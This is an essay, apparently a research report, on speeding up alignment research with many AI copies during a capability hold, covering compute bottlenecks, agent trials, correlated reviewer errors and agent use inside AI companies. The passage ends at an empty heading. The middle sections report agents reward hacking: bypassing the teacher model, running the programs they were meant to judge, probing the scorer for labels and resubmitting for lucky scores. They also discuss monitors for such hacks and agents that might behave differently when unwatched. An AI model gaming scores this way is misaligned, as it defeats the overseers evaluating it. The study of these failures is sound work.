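Most claims about how AI models behave have to be tested on an actual model, unlike a proof, which a computer can check. Within an hour, a copy of an AI model can devise a new method for training models to be honest and write the code for it. But testing the method requires training a model with it, which takes the same amount of chip time whether there is one copy or a million.

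Economists describe work that needs two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a·C^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the rate of research progress, C is experiment compute, and L is research labor, both human and AI. All three are multiples of their starting levels, so each begins at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The exponent r, which is at most 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 the inputs are interchangeable, and the lower r is, the more the scarcer input holds back progress. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). Economists call the inputs substitutes when it is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

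Suppose a company with 1,000 human researchers adds the 173,000 workdays a day from the running example, so that its labor grows 174-fold. With a = 0.5, r = −1 and unchanged experiment compute, progress rises to 2/(1/1 + 1/174), or about 2 times the starting rate. If the company also gets ten times the experiment compute, progress rises to 2/(1/10 + 1/174), or about 19 times. These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on r:

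| r | Elasticity | Progress with 174 times the labor | Progress with ten times the compute as well | Limit with unlimited labor but unchanged compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 19 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.2 | 28 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 7.0 | 34 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 42 | None |
| 0.61 | 2.6 | 60 | 73 | None |

Duplicated work and tasks that only humans can do would lower all the progress figures.

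### Estimates of how far labor can replace compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute from AI companies' purchases. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If it can easily replace labor, companies should have spent a larger share of their budgets on it. The paper uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how compute per employee changed with the ratio of wages to compute prices. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that labor and compute are strong substitutes.

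They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, defined as its research compute divided by its training compute. Frontier models have grown so fast that an experiment near their size has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power has become cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

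The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate doesn't reflect any observed change in that number. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

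Both economists later contributed to a larger study that calls their findings inconclusive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute, then compare the teams' progress. Using AI labor instead of human labor would make the experiment cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could run the AI-labor version on its alignment teams early in a hold and use the result to decide how to divide its chips.

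*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes randomized compute budgets. In the meantime, it assumes an elasticity of 1 and gives compute a weight of two thirds, which cuts the estimated returns to software research to about a third. With that weight, 174 times the labor would yield 5.6 times the progress, rather than the 13 times shown in the table.

Estimates from other industries are mostly lower. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range for r of −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speedup from unlimited labor to between about 2 and 100 times. It argues that AI research is probably less constrained. The industrial studies typically cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labor to capital, so they are a poor basis for predicting the effect of a hundredfold change. Over longer periods,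 firms also reorganize to use whatever is abundant. AI researchers can also replace a large experiment with a small one, an option with no obvious equivalent in manufacturing.

Forethought's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0, which gives 7 to 13 times the progress in the worked example. That guess rests partly on the expectation that AI workers will become smarter as well as more numerous. They would not become smarter if frontier capability were held fixed, so r could be lower in that case.

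### The slow corporations

Greenblatt approached the question with the thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It compares three imaginary AI companies that use the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
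| Their quality | Today's median at a frontier company | Today's mix, after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. A calendar year would feel like 50 years to them, and their experiments would seem to run on a fiftieth of the chips.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The improvement in labor from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster has to explain why today's balance of labor and compute is special.

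With r = −1, the production function has a special point at the current amount of labor, because a tenth of that labor makes progress 5.5 times slower, while ten times as much makes it only 1.8 times faster. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much barely helps. He doubts that AI research is like this, because its available compute grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years and neither labor nor compute became a hard bottleneck.

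A critic replied that the real bottleneck could be near-frontier experiments, whose number did not grow over that time. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size, though this would mean giving up about four years of algorithmic progress. The critic found this plausible, but doubted that experiments on models as weak as GPT-2 (2019) could ever have led to today's reasoning models.

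The argument supports a smaller speedup for most capability holds than for AutomatedCorp, whose researchers all match the best humans. A hold at a lower capability level would provide as many researchers, and they might work as fast, but they would not be as good.

### Experiments in alignment research

Holding frontier capability fixed would weaken the objection about near-frontier experiments. Forethought points out that the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If frontier training runs stop growing, each new chip will increase the number of experiments that can be run at or near full size.

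Much alignment research doesn't need to train a frontier-scale model at all. What it needs depends on the type of experiment:

| Experiment | Compute needed | Possible if all weights are frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming, evaluations and tests of monitors | Inference on the frontier model | Yes |
| Interpretability | Inference with access to the model's internals, often plus training small helper models | Partly |
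| Planting a flaw in a model to see whether auditors find it | Some further training of an existing model | No |
| Comparing ways to train a model to be honest | Many training runs, most of them small, with some near the frontier | No |
| Testing how pretraining data affect a model's values | A new pretraining run for each version of the data | No |

Extra copies are therefore most useful for the work in the first two rows, where running the model is most of the cost. In the last two rows, their usefulness depends on whether small experiments predict results at full scale. The evidence on this comes from capabilities research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements. Half of them would have been possible on no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took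 to train GPT-2. But Josephson, of the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate.

Experiments on small models may be less reliable for alignment research. A small model may be unable to deceive its testers or detect that it is being tested, so a method that appears to make it honest could fail on a model that can do both. The same problem limits what researchers can learn while frontier capability is held fixed, because no amount of compute lets them experiment on the more capable models they are preparing for.

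### Chips freed for safety experiments

Stopping frontier training runs would free only a minority of the chips that AI companies use for R&D. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs behind released models accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

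The gain for safety research therefore depends mainly on whether the company stops experiments aimed at raising capability as well as final training runs. Suppose a company spends 5 percent of its R&D compute on safety experiments. If it stops only its final training runs and moves their 10 percent of R&D compute to safety experiments, the compute for those experiments triples. If it moves all of its R&D compute to safety experiments, they get 20 times as much. With r = −1 and 174 times the labor running on separate chips, progress would be about 6 times the starting rate in the first case and 36 times in the second.

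In practice, copies and experiments compete for the same chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes this to an extreme and argues that a company should run no AI researchers at all unless their ideas are better than those of the best humans. The production function supports a milder conclusion. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and 50,000 chips for experiments, and then receives the running example's 100,000 chips. With r = −1, its options are:

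| Share of new chips used for copies | Labor | Experiment compute | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 174 | 1 | 2.0 |
| None | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 percent | 18.3 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

The best share of chips for running copies is about 14 percent if r is −1 and about 75 percent if r is 0, so a company that doesn't know r could easily misallocate most of its chips. Companies are moving toward more copies. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this announcement, found almost no public data on how much companies spend on such inference.

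### Getting more from each experiment

Better research decisions can partly make up for a shortage of chips. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers discuss how abundant labor could remove subtle bugs, monitor every experiment and stop hopeless ones early. Some expect this to have only a small effect, while others think the effect could be very significant.

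*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model and human, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task is the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the chip time the baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needs.

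Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. If the result carried over to alignment research, it would equal having 2.3 times the experiment compute. In the worked example with r = −1, progress would then be 4.5 times the starting rate instead of twice.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but this trend runs across successive new models, so a hold would stop it. Another year of the trend would have raised the multiplier another 16-fold and brought progress in the example to about 60 times the starting rate. A hold that begins too early gives up much of this efficiency.

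An unchanged model can gain a little by thinking longer. Jaffe and Sherburn changed the scaffold of Claude Opus 5.0 so that the model had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and to set conditions for stopping an experiment. Its efficiency rose 1.38-fold for 53 percent more money, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain.

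These tasks are easier to score than most alignment research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the human experts had seen their scores. But if Opus 5.5 lost a similar proportion, its advantage over the experts would almost disappear.

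TasteVal also gives the model a problem to solve, whereas alignment researchers have to decide which problems to use scarce chips on. Anthropic built a separate test of that judgment, called TASTE, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Although Anthropic looked for pairs on which experienced researchers agreed, it estimates that human researchers would match the test's preferred answers only 77 percent of the time.

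## Trials of AI agents on alignment research and the problem of checking their work

In 2026, several teams gave AI agents whole research problems and compared their work with that of humans. The agents beat human researchers on alignment problems where a program could score the results, but did badly on open-ended AI research, where an expert has to read the work to judge it.

### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

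If AI systems become smarter than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. Researchers study this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by letting a small model stand in for people. The small model labels examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. The larger model may still end up better than its teacher, because it already knows a lot that the teacher doesn't. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much better:

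PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and C is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If W is 60 percent, C is 80 percent and S is 65 percent, the PGR is 0.25.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a trial in which nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. Jan Leike, who proposed the alignment MVP in 2022, is a co-author. A teacher model with half a billion weights and a student with four billion had to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each agent proposed ideas, trained models, sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR score, and shared findings and code with the other agents. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published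 methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time, and they only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions for scoring, so some of the 0.97 probably reflects fitting the test.

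The methods worked only partly on other datasets and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset, which was still double the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's own training system to train Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that had previously scored 0.78. The method improved the model's score by half a point, which could be chance. They suspect they applied it too crudely, but also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

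The agents cheated as well. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, which bypassed the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some learned the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified the entries, but some shortcuts also worked on the harder test data meant to expose them.

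The trial also gives some evidence on how much copies duplicate one another's ideas. In the main run, each agent had a different, loosely worded research direction. When nine agents started without one, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached nearly three times the human baseline.

### Training away ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on work closer to everyday alignment research. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train an open-weight model with 2 to 7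 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip. Inference cost about $4 per agent-hour, or at most about $960 per failure, excluding the chips used for training.

Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance, combined over three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate check rejected methods that made the model worse at general tasks. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost always to longer conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke the failure.

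For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each was paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The scoring rule was also harsh on a single attempt, because a method scored zero overall unless it improved every benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

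Chen and colleagues therefore see the result more as a way to divide the work than as a contest. People choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. Human ideas were not much use as starting points, since thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

A smaller experiment tested Leike's plan in miniature by having one model help align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, with an ECI score of 156, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that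 audit, so the two versions of Opus 4.8 may differ more in alignment than these scores suggest.

These methods need a benchmark to optimize. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes. Freezing all weights to hold capability fixed would also rule out the training that both trials relied on.

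### Choosing what to measure and finding cheats

In both trials, people decided what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an October study from Meta, tested whether agents could make that decision. An agent running the model Muse Spark 1.1 built a benchmark of ten tasks for research agents and revised it over ten rounds. The benchmark was meant to be valid but hard, so lower scores for the models taking it were better.

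With no human direction, the agent chose its own topic and produced a benchmark on which Muse Spark itself scored 90 out of 100. For another benchmark, a person asked in one sentence for tasks on whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the reviewers' objections, and Muse Spark scored 84. When people instead supplied a detailed specification and selected the source material, its score fell to 43.5. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building the benchmarks, scored 98, 83 and 66 respectively. The undirected result comes from a single run on a different topic, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

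Human direction helped a lot here but not at all in the trial by Chen and colleagues, probably because people had already chosen good benchmarks for that trial. Human judgment seems to help most before there is a score to optimize. In alignment research, that stage includes deciding which behavior would be dangerous and what would count as evidence of it.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models can find reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without doing the intended task) in the records of research agents. Of the 169 records, 41 contained hacks that the agents had committed and 128 contained hacks that a model had inserted. The median record had 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one hacking command. Claude Opus 5 was the best monitor, with an F1 score of 65 out of 100, a measure that reflects both missed hacks and false alarms. On average, it found 73 percent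 of the hacking commands in a record, and 30 percent of the commands it flagged were not hacks.

Claude Opus 4.8 found only 55 percent. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in their own trial and confirmed it in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. They gave it a scaffold designed for long records and only needed it to flag an attempt, not find the exact command, but the true rate could still be noticeably higher.

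### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score altogether. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the answers like conference submissions. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days with $3,000 for inference and separate funds for chips. The papers' authors rejected both submissions, giving them overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6.

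The agents completed all the engineering without help, but their research judgment was much worse. They tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and left more than half of the inference budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

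The sample was only two papers, partly because each needed days of work from an expert on its exact question. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and developers have released stronger models since.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this problem is especially serious for alignment. They borrow Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as identifying a bus in a photograph, because almost anyone can check the answer. The dangerous ones are those where people make systematic errors of judgment.

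Capabilities research usually has a clear target, so developers can train a model, run a benchmark, change something and try again. Alignment researchers most want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't measure that directly. They use substitutes such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internals and experiments on weaker models. It takes fuzzy judgment to decide how much these reveal about the real system, and to combine all the evidence into an overall estimate of the risk.

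Other sciences have made bad judgments too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous ether, and abandoned the idea only after experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not have time to correct their mistakes, because a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

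This argument doesn't require any AI to be deceptive. Bowkis and colleagues expect honest AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones for several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so telling the tested model that it is in a test.
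- Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
- Later research may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
- Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Correct papers can also mislead. Suppose ten papers each report some evidence that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their behavior. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails. A reader who counts them as independent findings will be far too confident, even if each paper stated its own uncertainty correctly.

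### What a hundred agreeing copies are worth

Suppose that half of all proposed safety methods are flawed and that copies of one model review them. In 5 percent of the flawed methods, the flaw is one the model can't recognize, so every copy approves. Each copy misses any other flaw 5 percent of the time, independently of the other copies. For simplicity, the copies approve every sound method. The chance that n copies all approve a flawed method is:

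0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05^n

The chance that a flawed method gets past every copy is 9.75 percent with one copy, 5.2 percent with two, and 5 percent with a hundred. One approval lowers the chance that a method is flawed from 50 percent to about 9 percent. A hundred approvals lower it only to about 5 percent, and more copies would not help. If the copies' errors were fully independent, a hundred approvals would leave practically no doubt.

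Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI reviewers share errors in practice. They use a standard formula for the number of independent reviewers that n correlated ones are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. For a hundred reviewers, the formula gives:

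| Average error correlation (ρ) | Independent reviewers that 100 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Any number of reviewers is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent reviewers. The formula describes how precisely a group can estimate an average, so it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

The value of 0.56 comes from three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would be. Copies of a single model are probably even more alike, since only their instructions, what they have read and chance make them differ.

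### Checking with different models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the models were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. These results weaken the hope that models from several companies could check one another.

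The overlap is larger in forecasting, which resembles a safety assessment more closely than these questions do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters.

The models that people would most want as reviewers may make the most similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Among leading models, Hossain and colleagues found almost no advantage in choosing different developers. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones did more to make the group independent, taking it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent reviewers to 3.8. However, the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time,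 slightly less than the 93.3 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved without the weaker models.

Disagreement between models could still show people which answers to check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so people who checked every question on which the models disagreed would see nearly all of the majority vote's mistakes. They would miss only the few questions on which every model gave the same wrong answer, though in safety research those could be the most important.

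### Spot checks, oversight and generalization

People could also check a random sample of the work. If 2.4 percent of results contained a flaw, reviewers who recognized every flaw they saw would need to check about 125 results to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Reviewers who recognized only half of the flaws would need to check about 250. If they couldn't recognize the flaws, no sample would be large enough. Spot checks therefore work well against careless mistakes and known forms of cheating, but poorly against the errors that most worry Bowkis and colleagues.

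An agent could instead pick the most important papers for people to read, but people would then depend on its judgment of what is important. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents write a few new papers that summarize the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent would read only those papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, which would test how much the new papers left out.

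Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AIs on work too hard for people to judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AIs argue over an answer until a person has to judge only one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using such methods for a safety assessment. When the assessment is split into smaller steps, some will still need difficult judgments, such as how much evidence an experiment on one model provides about another. The person or program that combines the steps must also know how the steps' uncertainties are related, and existing methods have no good way to work that out. Splitting up the assessment still helps if each step is easier to judge than the whole.

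Better weak-to-strong methods could help here, which is one reason Anthropic gives for choosing that problem for its agents. If a method worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents on fuzzy tasks, though this training could also make the agents more capable.

Another approach trains agents on questions that people can grade and relies on good habits carrying over to questions people can't grade. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, proposes grading how agents respond to evidence and whether they identify important uncertainties, on topics where graders have no strong opinions. Developers could then withhold research published after 2020 and see whether the agents rediscover its main results. The agents would only need better judgment than the people they replace. Clymer accepts that this fails if the agents are already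 pursuing other aims.

A commenter on the post objected that agents might behave differently once they could tell that nobody could grade their work. Hiding this from them might require withholding so much knowledge that they would be poor researchers. Bowkis and colleagues add that without some way to judge the harder task, nobody can confirm that good habits have carried over to it. Having agents rediscover past results is a partial answer, because people already know those results, but it can't cover problems that arise only with more capable systems.

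### How review time limits usable output

When copies are plentiful, the amount of research people can use depends on how much of it they can check. Let v be the time a person needs to check some work, as a share of the AI workdays that went into it. A company with H reviewers can then check at most H/v workdays of AI labor a day. In the running example, the chips supply 173,000 workdays a day. With 1,000 researchers who do nothing except review, the limits are:

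| Review time per AI workday | v | AI workdays checked per day | Share of the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50 percent | 2,000 | 1 percent |
| 48 minutes | 10 percent | 10,000 | 6 percent |
| About 5 minutes | 1 percent | 100,000 | 58 percent |

To check everything, the reviewers would have to spend less than three minutes on each AI workday.

On crisp tasks, v can be very small. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to narrow about 150 attempts per failure to one leading method, so nobody had to study the rest closely. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying their agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. Each paper in Kirgis and colleagues' trial took days to grade, which suggests a much larger v for open-ended research. For some work, v may exceed 100 percent, and extra copies then add nothing. Another commenter on Clymer's post reported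 that finding and fixing a model's subtle mistakes in mathematics took longer than doing the work from scratch.

AI reviewers could reject bad work before people see it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that predicted conference decisions with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for human reviewers. Those decisions are a weak standard, since about half of the papers accepted by one leading AI conference would have failed a second review. AI reviewers found many of the real problems in the papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, so they could save people a lot of time on obviously weak work. But people would still be left with the flaws that both the AI agents and the AI reviewers had missed.

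Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that human understanding and verification will be the main bottleneck as long as people check the work. If people need several months to be satisfied that the AIs are safe to rely on, AIs working at 500 times human speed will finish only slightly sooner than those working at 20 times. The post therefore proposes that people eventually stop checking most of the work and let the AIs manage further alignment research. Before that, developers would have to rule out scheming and test whether the AIs do good work on difficult, open-ended tasks. Those tests would have to predict how the AIs behave on work that nobody can check, so this plan also depends on generalization.

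Until people are willing to defer in this way, more chips can't raise usable output much once the reviewers are fully occupied. A developer can train more reviewers, turn fuzzy questions into crisp ones where possible, and build tools that shorten each review. A longer hold also gives reviewers more time to check the copies' work. With v at 10 percent, the 1,000 reviewers would need about 17 working days to check what the running example's chips produce in one day.

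## Measured effects of AI agents on research inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents every day in their own research, as well as in trials limited to a single problem, and in 2026 both companies published figures on this daily use. The figures measure how much the agents run, how much code and how many experiments they produce, how often they complete the tasks people give them, and how fast the research advances.

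Some of the gain from using more AI agents is lost at each step between running them and making research progress. An agent can run all night without finishing its task. If it does finish, the code may test a bad idea, and a good idea may have to wait for chips or a reviewer. Agent use can therefore grow more than fiftyfold while research becomes only about twice as fast, which is roughly what the figures from 2026 show.

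### How much the agents run

By June 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research department was producing 56 times as many output tokens with AI as in November 2025, OpenAI reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, also gives the agents' total running time in eight-hour workdays. OpenAI updated its figures on November 18 in a second *Research acceleration* report, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarize:

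| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays of running time per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Daily use by the median researcher, at list prices | $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | $7,000 | $23,000 |

"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and infrastructure engineers. The median rose fourfold in about two months, which fits the trend that *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, Epoch AI) found in the same data.

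Spending is a poor measure of labor because it also rises when people switch to a more expensive model. A researcher who moved all their work from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 2.5 times as much per token, could spend four times as much while using only 1.6 times as many tokens. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also names changes in the models' behavior and scaffolds as possible causes of the higher spending. Running time rose less than twofold over the same two months.

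A survey in the November report allows a rough estimate of how much labor agents add. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without, agents multiply the team's labor by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Each remaining researcher gets the equivalent of two thirds of a colleague from 5.7 agent workdays, so an agent workday is worth about an eighth of a human one.

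The same answer gives another estimate of k, the number of tokens an AI uses to do a human workday of research. If $2,400 buys two thirds of a workday, a full workday costs $3,600. At Fable 5.2's list prices, that pays for about 250 million new tokens, compared with 100 million in the running example. The example's chips would then supply about 69,000 workdays a day instead of 173,000. This is a very loose estimate, since it applies Anthropic's prices to OpenAI's agents and relies on answers to a hypothetical question. Researchers who don't pay for their tokens may also use many of them on things of little value.

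### Code and experiments

Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An October securities filing puts the share for September at over 90 percent. Neither number measures speed, because Claude could write 90 percent of the code without the company producing any more of it. But the filing also reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

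A 45-fold rise in code doesn't mean 45 times as much research. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on other work, and every project needs the two in the same proportion. If coding took no time, the researcher could finish twice as many projects and would write twice as much code. If code rises much more than that, each project is using more of it, and the extra code is probably worth less than the code people would have written anyway.

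Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used a model of this kind to work out what Anthropic's earlier figure, an eightfold rise in merged code, implies about research productivity. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One example from the discussion of his post is a team that can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

Someone also has to read the code. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the new bottleneck, The Decoder reports.

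OpenAI also counts experiments, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company's compute had grown a lot too, so agents may account for only part of the increase. OpenAI's technical support provides more direct evidence of saved time. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for troubleshooting experiments. One of those teams stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements.

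OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating results. In January, the largest category was writing research and infrastructure code. By August, agents were doing much more of every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning still accounted for very few of the tokens.

### How often agents succeed

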